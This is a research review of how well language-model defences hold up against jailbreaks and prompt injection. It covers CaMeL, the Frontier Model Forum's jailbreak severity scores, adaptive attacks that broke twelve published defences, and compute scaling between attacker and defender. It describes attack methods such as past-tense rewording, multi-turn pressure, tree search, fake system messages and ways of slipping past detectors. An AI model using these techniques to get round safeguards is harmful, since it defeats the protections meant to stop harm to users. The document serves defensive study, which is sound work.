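Some systems are designed on the assumption that an attacker will eventually fool the model, so they restrict what can happen next. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the steps of a task form a small program that a separate system runs. This system tracks where each piece of data came from and, before any action such as sending an email, checks whether the rules allow data from that source to be used that way. A sentence hidden in a gardening website might convince the model to forward the user's private emails, but the system could still block the action. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that this design therefore withstands unfamiliar injections better than methods that look for suspicious text. However, the restrictions also interfere with legitimate tasks, since a user may want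 the assistant to do what an email asks. Nor does checking actions stop a web page from making the assistant's summary wrong. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also warns that strong guarantees about where information can flow are difficult to give because the programs use a limited form of Python.

Simpler restrictions can help too. OpenAI advises people to use Atlas without logging in when a task doesn't require it, and the agent asks for confirmation before some purchases and emails. In Zenity's tests, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase, but the researchers then got another company's shopping assistant to complete it. A limit on one agent may not work if that agent can pass the task to another. The UK's cyber security centre has recommended focusing on limiting damage, according to *OpenAI признава* on the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg.

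### Deciding what to fix first

A developer that expects a steady supply of jailbreaks needs some way to rank them. In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a framework for jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains how it gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

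| Score | A jailbreak gets 0 if | A jailbreak gets 3 if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | it offers nothing beyond existing tools | the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | it works for one action or target | it works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | an expert has to guide it throughout | a novice can run it with little effort |
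| Ease of discovery | finding it takes a lot of money or special access | anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, so a famous jailbreak that anyone can use will rank below an obscure one if the famous one only gets the model to do what a free tool already does. Developers should still deal with a problem that scores zero, but through ordinary security procedures.

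How a jailbreak compares with existing tools changes over time. Anthropic's earlier draft, from July 2026, illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would get the lowest rating because every scanner detects the flaw. Under the draft, assessors can also raise a jailbreak's rating if no fix is likely soon.

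The Forum invited comments on its provisional framework until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads the testing organisation FAR.AI, criticises developers who dispute how serious a reported jailbreak is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't promise to act at all. A shared severity scale could settle disputes over seriousness, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to fix the vulnerability.

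### When patching isn't enough

When outsiders find an attack first, the patch may come after the harm. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate where a single reply could do great damage. They think it suits cases where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs a long series of replies and the developer has time to notice. An email agent falls between these cases. It can't cause a catastrophe by obeying one malicious instruction, but the user can't take back a private message after a stranger has read it.

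Patching also depends on the developer controlling the model. OpenAI could give every Atlas user a new version because the agent runs on OpenAI's systems. A company that releases a model's weights for anyone to download can publish a better version later, but it can't remove existing copies or make users run a classifier alongside them. Resistance trained into the weights before release therefore matters much more for these models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate in tests by the startup Gray Swan. Within 15 attacks, prompt injections succeeded 94.3% of the time against NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. These models differ in many other ways, so the figures don't show how much of the gap comes from releasing the weights.

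Even among closed models, one company's patches don't protect the public if another company leaves the same weakness unfixed. In July 2026, FAR.AI attacked four leading models with combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. The result for the last two models is some of the best evidence for the maintenance view, since it suggests that developers can fix publicly known weaknesses. But an attacker who fails with one model can switch to another. Under a scale like the Forum's, a poorly protected rival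 might even make a jailbreak of a well-protected model look less urgent, because attackers could already get the same help elsewhere.

Attackers can also target the classifiers. Participants in the paid testing programme found no universal jailbreaks for the third system in Cunningham and colleagues' table, but experts working outside the programme with automated tools found some after substantial effort. The final version may be stronger, but its 1,736 hours of testing don't show how it would hold up against a similar team. Adaptive attacks have broken other detectors too. Ball and colleagues' theorem about fast filters doesn't directly apply to a probe, which reads the results of the model's own computation, but that doesn't prove the probe is safe.

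## How trained defences fare against attacks they have not seen

Patching a model makes it safer in the long run only if what it learns from one attack helps against the next. An "unseen attack" can be anything from the training attack run for a little longer to a kind of conversation the developer never thought of. A claim that a model resists unseen attacks therefore means little unless we know how much those attacks differed from its training data. The scale below orders attacks from least to most novel for an example model trained on suffix attacks.

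| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the effort | The same suffix search with ten times as many steps |
| The algorithm | Suffixes found by a different search method |
| The position | The same odd tokens at the start of the prompt |
| The class of attack | A reworded request, or a long conversation |
| The attacker's knowledge of the finished model | Any of the above, chosen because it works on this model |

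The adaptive attacker in the last row doesn't have to invent anything and can start from known tricks.

### Longer runs and small changes

A model trained against one attack can resist longer runs of that attack and still fail when the attack changes slightly. Howe and colleagues' text classifiers resisted longer suffix searches but not the same kind of attack at the start of the text. A new search algorithm alone can also defeat a trained model. Wong and colleagues trained image classifiers with plain one-step attacks, and the classifiers got every image wrong under a many-step search, although both attacks had the same limit on pixel changes.

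Attackers usually extend an attack on a commercial model by making more attempts, which raises the chance that one succeeds. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by Gray Swan, strong prompt injections got through to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figures would have been 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The slower rise suggests that some test cases are much harder to break than others.

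The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed on all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

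### Rewording a request, or spreading it over a conversation

Changing the class of attack exposed much larger gaps in the models of 2024. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tested harmful requests reworded as questions about the past, such as asking how people used to do something instead of how to do it. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests. With 20 past-tense versions of each request, at least one worked for 88% of them. The paper also found that adding past-tense examples to the training data could fix the problem, so models could learn to refuse such requests but hadn't seen enough of them.

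The same year, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li and colleagues had people attack hardened models over several turns. The attackers succeeded on more than 70% of the harmful requests, whereas the reported success rates of automated single-turn attacks against the same defences were in single digits. Rando and colleagues cite this work for their claim that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs.

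Both results are now out of date for the leading commercial models, but small open models of that generation are still in use. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, ran the same 250 prompts on seven open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. A language model rated the replies as at least partly harmful for 7.7% of plain requests, 14.0% of role-play prompts, 53.4% of requests framed as hypothetical and 62.3% of requests disguised with codes, odd spellings or other languages. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused every plain request but gave an at least partly harmful reply to 62% of the disguised ones.

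These figures probably exaggerate the danger. The judge rated only 7.1% of the replies to disguised requests as fully harmful, and nobody has properly checked its ratings against human ratings. An earlier, simpler judge searched for stock refusal phrases but missed those with curly apostrophes. As a result, at least 80 of the 472 attacks it counted as successful had been refused. This error created an apparent gap between two Llama models that disappeared under the new judge.

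*AttentionSwitch* (2026) did much better on attacks outside its training data. It selects a small number of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and learns how much to strengthen or weaken each one. The table shows the results when the training data contained only one kind of harmful example.

| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected (average) | Harmless requests refused (over-refusal test) |
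|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people only | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| GCG suffixes only | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 10.1% |

The model trained on plain requests had seen no jailbreaks, yet it did about as well as the one trained on all three kinds. It did generalise to new classes of attack, but the result also suggests that the model learned to recognise harmful subjects however they were disguised, and that the attacks in the training data added little. However, an average over known classes of attack does not estimate what an attacker could do after studying the modified model.

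For the newest commercial models, the closest results to Li and colleagues' test come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in late 2026. It includes single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. A single attempt at a chemical-weapons jailbreak succeeds 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, so a low score is better evidence of generalisation than one on a public list. But iAfrica reports that the models' safeguards for both chemical and biological weapons weaken under sustained pressure.

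GPT-5.6 had improved little on long interactions, but OpenAI says that new training techniques made GPT-6 Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of actions. In a collection of cyberattack jailbreak tests that OpenAI designed and ran itself, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

### Disguise, persuasion and search

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an outside study of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, compares fixed and adaptive attacks on the same requests. An automated tool attacked the models with 7,826 harmful requests and had access only to their replies. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judges, all language models from different companies, rated the reply as harmful.

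| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search, which revises the prompt after each refusal | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row shows the share of attempts that worked, with six disguises tried on each request. In the other two rows, each request got one rewording or one search, so the share of attempts that worked is also the share of requests for which the attack worked.

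Fixed disguises almost never worked against Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Developers have evidently trained these models to handle attacks that still fool small open models, though the two studies judged success differently. The tree search succeeded about 50 times as often as the disguises against Opus 4.8 and more than 100 times as often against Fable 5. The search was only three levels deep, and when it succeeded, it usually did so within one or two revisions. Testing only fixed disguises would have missed nearly all the successful attacks on these models.

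Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search came mostly from replying less often. It replied to 56% of the search's attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts each model answered, the search succeeded about equally often, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Declining to reply more often makes a model safer, but it doesn't necessarily make the model better at handling the attacks it does answer.

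Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the weakest. One persuasive rewording worked on it about 18 times as often as on Fable 5, so resistance to this kind of attack apparently did not carry over from Fable 5 to its successor. Part of the difference may come from the attacker, though, because Franco switched to a newer attacking model before testing Fable 5.1. The success rates would also change under a stricter or looser rule for judging harm, since one judge rated 20% of the candidate successes as harmful while the other four each rated between 58% and 67% as harmful.

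Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the company says its safeguards for cybersecurity and biology are as robust as Fable 5.1's and block fewer harmless requests. In Franco's test, Fable 5.1 did worst in other areas. For example, persuasion worked on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation.

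### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported what is still the most thorough test of adaptive attacks on published defences. They attacked twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, each with the method they thought most likely to break it. Three of the defences change the prompt, three train the model on attacks, four add a detector, and two rely on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know.

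The attacks came from four families, which all follow the same loop: propose candidates, score them against the defended system, and use the best to propose better ones.

- **Gradients.** Nasr and colleagues used GCG, the suffix search, on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model with no safety training proposed an attack, saw the reply and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 of these sessions for each test case and trained the attacker on the results.
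- **Evolutionary search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising attacks from a pool, producing eight new candidates at a time, and another model scored each one from 1 to 10. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per test case.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes over 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded to their attacks.

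Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. People beat every challenge they faced. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that the evolutionary search also attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours people, since many of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

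### Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign

The three defences trained on attacks are the closest to the subject of adversarial training, and each teaches the model something different.

Circuit Breakers trains the model so that the internal representations that lead to harmful text are pushed away from their usual values, which makes the model's output incoherent when it starts to produce such text. In principle this should protect against any jailbreak, because the training targets the harmful output rather than the wording of the request, but the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on 100% of test cases from HarmBench.

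StruQ, short for "structured queries", defends against prompt injection. It puts the user's instruction and the untrusted text in separate, marked sections, then trains the model on examples with instructions planted in the untrusted text, so that it learns to obey only the user's section. Nasr and colleagues used StruQ's own test, in which the attacker tries to make the model print a particular phrase. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every case they tested, usually by writing text that looked like an instruction from the system, which targets the distinction that StruQ trains the model to make.

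Nasr and colleagues checked all the attacks by hand because an automatic score could have misled them. When the attacker could also choose the target phrase, it learned to repeat the phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. This earned a high score but didn't show whether StruQ worked.

Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, trained to ignore injected instructions. Its training attacks followed templates and came from ordinary question-and-answer tasks without tools. Its reported attack success rate was still only 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as email and a calendar. The training had generalised to a new setting, but an evolutionary search for attacks raised the success rate to 96%.

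The researchers also attacked the original Llama model, so we can see what the training achieved. Each cell of the table gives the figure for the original model, then the figure for Meta SecAlign. The percentages are shares of 80 AgentDojo test cases, a smaller set than the one used for the 2% figure. The last column covers only the cases in which the search succeeded.

| Added defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries before success |
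|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% → 5% | 100% → 96% | 14 → 37 |
| PromptGuard, a detector | 35% → 4% | 99% → 95% | 22 → 53.5 |
| PIGuard, a detector | 1% → 0% | 61% → 64% | 45 → 93 |
| MELON, a hidden second run | 23% → 0% | 95% → 84% | 13 → 77 |

The training looks like an excellent defence against a fixed attack, but it made little difference to whether the attacker eventually succeeded against the model using the search, except in combination with MELON. The attacker did need between two and six times as many queries. This has some value because 37 attempts are easier to notice than 14, and an attacker who can plant only one web page and can't see the result may never get that many. But 37 queries are not a serious obstacle for an attacker who can practise on a copy of the model.

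Nasr and colleagues saw no completely new strategy among the attacks the search found. The attacks used codes, other languages, unusual formats and fake system messages, all of which researchers had already described. Meta SecAlign therefore failed mostly against new examples of familiar tricks, chosen and refined against it. A defence can do well against a new class of attack from a fixed list and still fail when an attacker adapts an old class to it.

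GPT-5 Mini was the most resistant model without any added defence. The fixed attack never worked on it, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases, with a median of 58 queries. The researchers expect a larger budget would have broken it too.

### Detectors, prompts and secrets

The other nine defences did little better. Reinforcement learning attacks broke RPO, which adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt, on 98% of test cases, and gradient-based attacks broke it on 96%. When detectors protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack got past three of the four (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) on at least 90% of cases. It got past the fourth, PIGuard, on 71%, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74% without it.

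Tests of MELON provide a rare measurement of how much knowing a defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same actions again, MELON attributes them to the untrusted text. On Llama, the search for attacks succeeded in 95% of cases when the attacker knew how MELON worked and in 76% without any information about it, so secrecy helped only a little.

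### What the twelve results leave open

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers generous resources. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of each defence's paper. Its score for the three trained defences included the probability the model gave to the reply the attacker wanted, which ordinary users can't see. These conditions suit a test of whether a defence is secure in principle, but the resulting percentages overstate the risk from a casual attacker.

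The defences also can't be ranked by these percentages, because the tests and attacks differed. The researchers followed each defence's original test where they could, so Circuit Breakers' 100% is for harmful requests, StruQ's 100% is for printing a phrase, and Meta SecAlign's 96% is for an agent's actions. They tried only the attacks that seemed most promising against each defence.

Nasr and colleagues did not test a defence trained with a strong inner search for attacks, which is the most important omission for adversarial training. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign do not repeatedly train a powerful attacker against the current model, and distributional adversarial training and GPT-5.6's training on GPT-Red's attacks both came after the study. The results are strong evidence that training on prepared attacks fails against an adaptive attacker, but they don't show whether training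 with a much better search would also fail.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes running several automated attackers against successive versions of Gemini. Some added defences did well against ordinary injections but much worse once the attackers adapted to them. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on injections generated by its automated attackers, teaching it to carry on with the user's task. The training made the model harder to attack, even for adaptive attackers, and had little effect on its ordinary abilities. But some attacks still succeeded, and the paper recommends combining such training with safeguards outside the model. These results are better evidence of generalisation than a static test would provide, though Google's attackers also generated the training data.

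### Prompt injection tests in late 2026

Developers' published results have improved a lot since Nasr and colleagues' study. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results for Claude Opus 5, released in July, and several other models. The table shows the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within the given number of attempts.

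| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not given | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not given | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 20.8% |

Opus 5 passed a hard test, but a static one, since the attacks came from a fixed collection. TechFeed reports that the benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. It also reports that Anthropic built the benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Gray Swan says its public competitions supply the attacks it tests with, so many of the benchmark's attacks probably come from contests such as the one Dziemian and colleagues describe.

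Surprisingly, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost exactly as vulnerable as GPT-5.5 on this benchmark, although in OpenAI's own held-out tests Sol was much more resistant than earlier models and withstood every replayed human attack. The two companies' tests use different scenarios and count success differently, which may explain some of the conflict. The resistance GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red may also carry over less well to attacks from other sources than OpenAI's figures suggest.

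By the end of the year, other companies' models had scores similar to Anthropic's. In Gray Swan's tracker, injections worked on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, about as rarely as on Gemini 4 Argon, and iAfrica puts Anthropic's models close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a much higher rate, 64.7%, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In October, OpenAI reported similarly strong resistance for GPT-6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the model robustness scores of 99.99% for direct injections and 97.13% for indirect ones, which are the greater danger for an agent that reads web pages and email.

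Static tests also become less informative as models approach perfect scores. The benchmark used for Opus 5 replaced one on which Claude models had scored nearly perfectly, and Wallace and colleagues say OpenAI's latest models have also saturated the commonly used robustness tests. A developer can achieve such scores either by making a model generally robust or by training it on attacks that resemble the test. Distinguishing between the two requires a new source of attacks, because the scores look the same.

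Anthropic's test of agents that use a web browser may be better evidence of generalisation. VentureBeat reports that professional red-teamers attacked Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments held out from training, and that the model did much worse there than in coding. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 scenarios, presumably the same ones. If the 129 cases were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. More importantly, the result is much stronger if people wrote new attacks for Opus 5 than if Anthropic replayed attacks that had worked on earlier models.

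In February 2026, Opus 4.6 stopped all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. A few months later, Shade, an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan, succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with additional safeguards. The two tests may differ in more than the model, so they don't prove that Opus 4.8 was weaker, but they do show that Anthropic's training had not made coding agents safe from injection, despite the earlier result.

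## Whether more computing power favours the attacker or the defender

More computing power helps both attackers and defenders, since a search for attacks succeeds more often the longer it runs and a model usually becomes more robust with more rounds of adversarial training. Whether the gap between them grows or shrinks as computing budgets rise depends on which side gains more.

### The balance as a slope

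Suppose a developer spends $D$ on adversarial training, and an attacker then has to spend $A$ to reach some fixed success rate. Measuring $A$ for several values of $D$ gives a curve. If the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where every doubling covers the same distance, then

$$A=c\,D^{s},$$

where $s$ is the slope of the line and $c$ is a constant. Doubling $D$ multiplies $A$ by $2^s$. If the slope were 0.5, for example, doubling the training budget would raise the attacker's bill by about 41%, and the developer would have to spend 100 times as much to make attacks ten times as expensive. With a slope of 1, the attacker's costs rise as fast as the developer's. With a slope below 1, an attacker who matches every doubling succeeds more and more often.

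A low slope means that the developer gets less and less for each extra dollar. Attacks may still be expensive, because their price also depends on $c$.

### Slopes measured on text classifiers

Howe and colleagues measured this balance with the training loop described earlier. They used open research models from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several Qwen2.5 models. The six classification tasks were to detect spam, judge whether a film review is positive, pick the more helpful of two conversations, pick the more harmless of two, check whether two passwords match, and find the longer of two words.

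All three attacks add tokens to the end of the text. GCG improves a suffix step by step using the model's gradients. BEAST builds a suffix one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step. The third attack tries random tokens until it succeeds or the budget runs out.

Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably safer. On the film-review task, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no difference.

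Extra search helped the attacker much more predictably. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ is the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly followed

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=k\,\kappa^{a},$$

where $k$ and $a$ depend on the model, task and attack. When successes are rare, the left-hand side is almost equal to $\rho$, so doubling the compute multiplies the success rate by about $2^a$.

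Adversarial training made the attacker's search succeed less often. On the spam task, an attack using 0.0001% of the compute of the model's original training worked 50% of the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training equivalent to 0.001% of the original training, it worked less than 10% of the time.

Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. They graphed the results without giving figures for the slopes, but every slope was below 1. This means that, for a model of any given size, the attacker benefited more than the defender when both doubled their compute.

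The whole curve shifted in the defender's favour as models got larger. Larger models needed fewer rounds of training than small ones to become equally robust, although each round took so much more compute that the total was higher. Attacking them also took more compute. If the trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it, but Howe and colleagues don't estimate how large it would have to be.

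Part of this shift would happen even if large models learned no more from each attack than small ones do. Suppose a model ten times as large needs the same number of training rounds and can be broken with the same number of search steps, so that training and attacking it each take ten times as much compute. With a slope of 0.5, using ten times as much compute to train the small model would have raised the compute needed to attack it only 3.2 times. The large model therefore looks better because every step of the attack has to run a bigger model. An attacker who can develop the attack on a small model and transfer it to the large one avoids that extra compute.

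### How the slope changes for unfamiliar attacks

Those slopes apply when the attacker uses the same attack that the developer trained against. Howe and colleagues also tested models against attacks they had not been trained on. Training on GCG made models of every size more resistant to BEAST, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. BEAST was the weaker attack in these tests, partly because they ran it with smaller settings than its designers had used for jailbreaks. Training on the weak random attack helped less against GCG. It reduced GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and large models gained less.

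Howe and colleagues then moved the GCG tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted the same kind of attack at the start of the text, though the researchers ran that test only once for each model because it was expensive.

The slope was even lower when the attack or its position differed from the one used in training. If the slope fell from 0.5 to 0.1, for example, doubling the training compute would increase the compute an attacker needs by 7% instead of 41%. Developers rarely know which attack they will face, so the slopes for familiar attacks probably overstate the benefit of more training.

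### From classifiers to chatbots

Howe and colleagues used classifiers because even a tiny model can learn to detect spam, which let them compare models across three orders of magnitude in size. Developers also use classifiers as filters, so this work has some direct practical relevance. But the results could mislead us about chatbots in either direction.

An attacker beats a spam filter by making it choose the wrong one of two labels, whereas someone attacking a chatbot usually needs a whole useful answer. But the spam filter's attacker can only add a few tokens to an email, while the chatbot's attacker can write anything. Many jailbreaks also begin with a person's idea, such as putting a request in the past tense, which takes almost no computing power, so a graph of the attacker's compute against the defender's leaves out the effort of coming up with the idea.

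Howe and colleagues trained on attacks found with GCG, which is slow. They suggest that searching a model's internal vectors, which needs less computing power, might move the slopes in the defender's favour. Continuous attacks search this way, but training on them helps only if the protection carries over to text.

Howe and colleagues ran one test on chat models, using GCG on harmful requests to Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models were consistently more robust. All the models had already been through safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones learned more from it. They didn't train the chat models any further, so the test doesn't show how much more compute an attacker needs when the defender uses more for adversarial training.

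More recently, Wallace and colleagues gave an attacking model different numbers of queries to a GPT-5-series defender. The share of test cases with at least one successful attack rose with the number of queries, and it rose faster when the attacker revised its earlier attempts than when it made the same number of independent ones. The experiment measures only what the attacker gains from more compute, but it shows that this gain depends on how the attacker uses the compute.

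### What more compute bought for image classifiers

Image researchers have measured the return on defensive compute in more detail. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 classifiers on CIFAR-10 images. They varied the size of the model, the strength of the training attack, the length of training and the amount of data, then took the best result at each level of compute. Accuracy under a standard set of attacks followed

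$$\text{accuracy}=C\times(\text{compute})^{0.01}.$$

With an exponent that small, doubling the compute would raise an accuracy of 70% to about 70.5%, and using ten times the compute would raise it to about 71.6%. The electricity bill grows almost in proportion to the compute. Extra synthetic images and the choice of training loss were among the best predictors of a model's robustness, so developers may gain more from improving their methods than from running the old ones for longer.

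Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for the point where those gains run out. They trained models of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted the loss with

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{M^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $M$ is the number of training images. Here $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants to fit. The first two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, but $E$ remains. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

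Their best model had 74% accuracy under attack, three percentage points above the previous record. They trained it on 300 million synthetic images, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The fitted curve levels off near 90%, and getting close to that would require about $10^{30}$ operations, nearly a billion times as many as their best model used. This would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

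People also scored about 90% on the attacked images in a small test by Bartoldson and colleagues. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted, so part of the apparent failure comes from a flawed test. That flaw doesn't explain the difference between 74% and 90%, though.

Neither study measures the balance between attacker and defender, because both hold the test attack fixed while giving the defender more computing power. Their results look worse for the defender than those of Howe and colleagues, whose training brought attack success rates below 5% at every model size. One likely reason is that an attacker who adds ten tokens to an email leaves all the original evidence in place, while an attacker who may alter every pixel of an image can damage the evidence. A chatbot is closer to the spam filter than to the image classifier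 in this respect, because a harmful request has to keep enough of its meaning for the model to answer it.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

A developer can also use extra compute when the model answers, by letting a reasoning model work through a problem in writing for longer before it replies. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this at OpenAI on o1-preview and o1-mini, which are now old models. The researchers did no adversarial training for the tasks in the study.

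In one set of tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker had written to make the model give a particular wrong answer. Stronger attacks worked more often, but at any fixed attack strength, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the attacker planted instructions in a web page the model had to read.

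Forty people then tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful attacks at each level and tested each one at the other four.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
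| Attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Raising the model's reasoning from the lowest level to the highest roughly doubled the attackers' work. That is useful, but it is much weaker protection than on arithmetic, where attack success rates were near zero. The three middle levels were about equally hard to attack, and with only 20 successes at each level, the small differences between them could be due to chance.

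Longer reasoning seems to work best alongside adversarial training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust. Its explanation is that a model can follow its safety rules on an attacked input only if parts of that input resemble something in its training data. The paper also finds that, if the model is robust enough to begin with, reasoning still helps when attackers can use gradients or images, where its benefit had seemed to fade. A developer could therefore gain more robustness from the same amount of reasoning by first training the model on some attacks.

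### Attacks that longer reasoning did not stop

Zaremba and colleagues found little benefit from extra reasoning on a set of requests for help with misconduct. An automated attacker, free to rephrase each request, soon succeeded at every level of reasoning. It usually removed any sign of bad intent, and the model then gave information that the judge counted as harmful but OpenAI's rules may well have allowed. Zaremba and colleagues blame this mismatch between the rules and the judge. More reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but it can't settle what an unclear one means. For example, a chatbot told not to spoil a detective novel could reason for an hour and still not know whether it may tell a reader that the butler is innocent.

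Reasoning also failed against an attacker who could insert internal vectors of any size directly into the model, which ordinary users can't do. The attacker's success rate quickly approached 100%. When the researchers limited the vectors' size, longer reasoning helped, although an attacker who could insert enough of them still did well.

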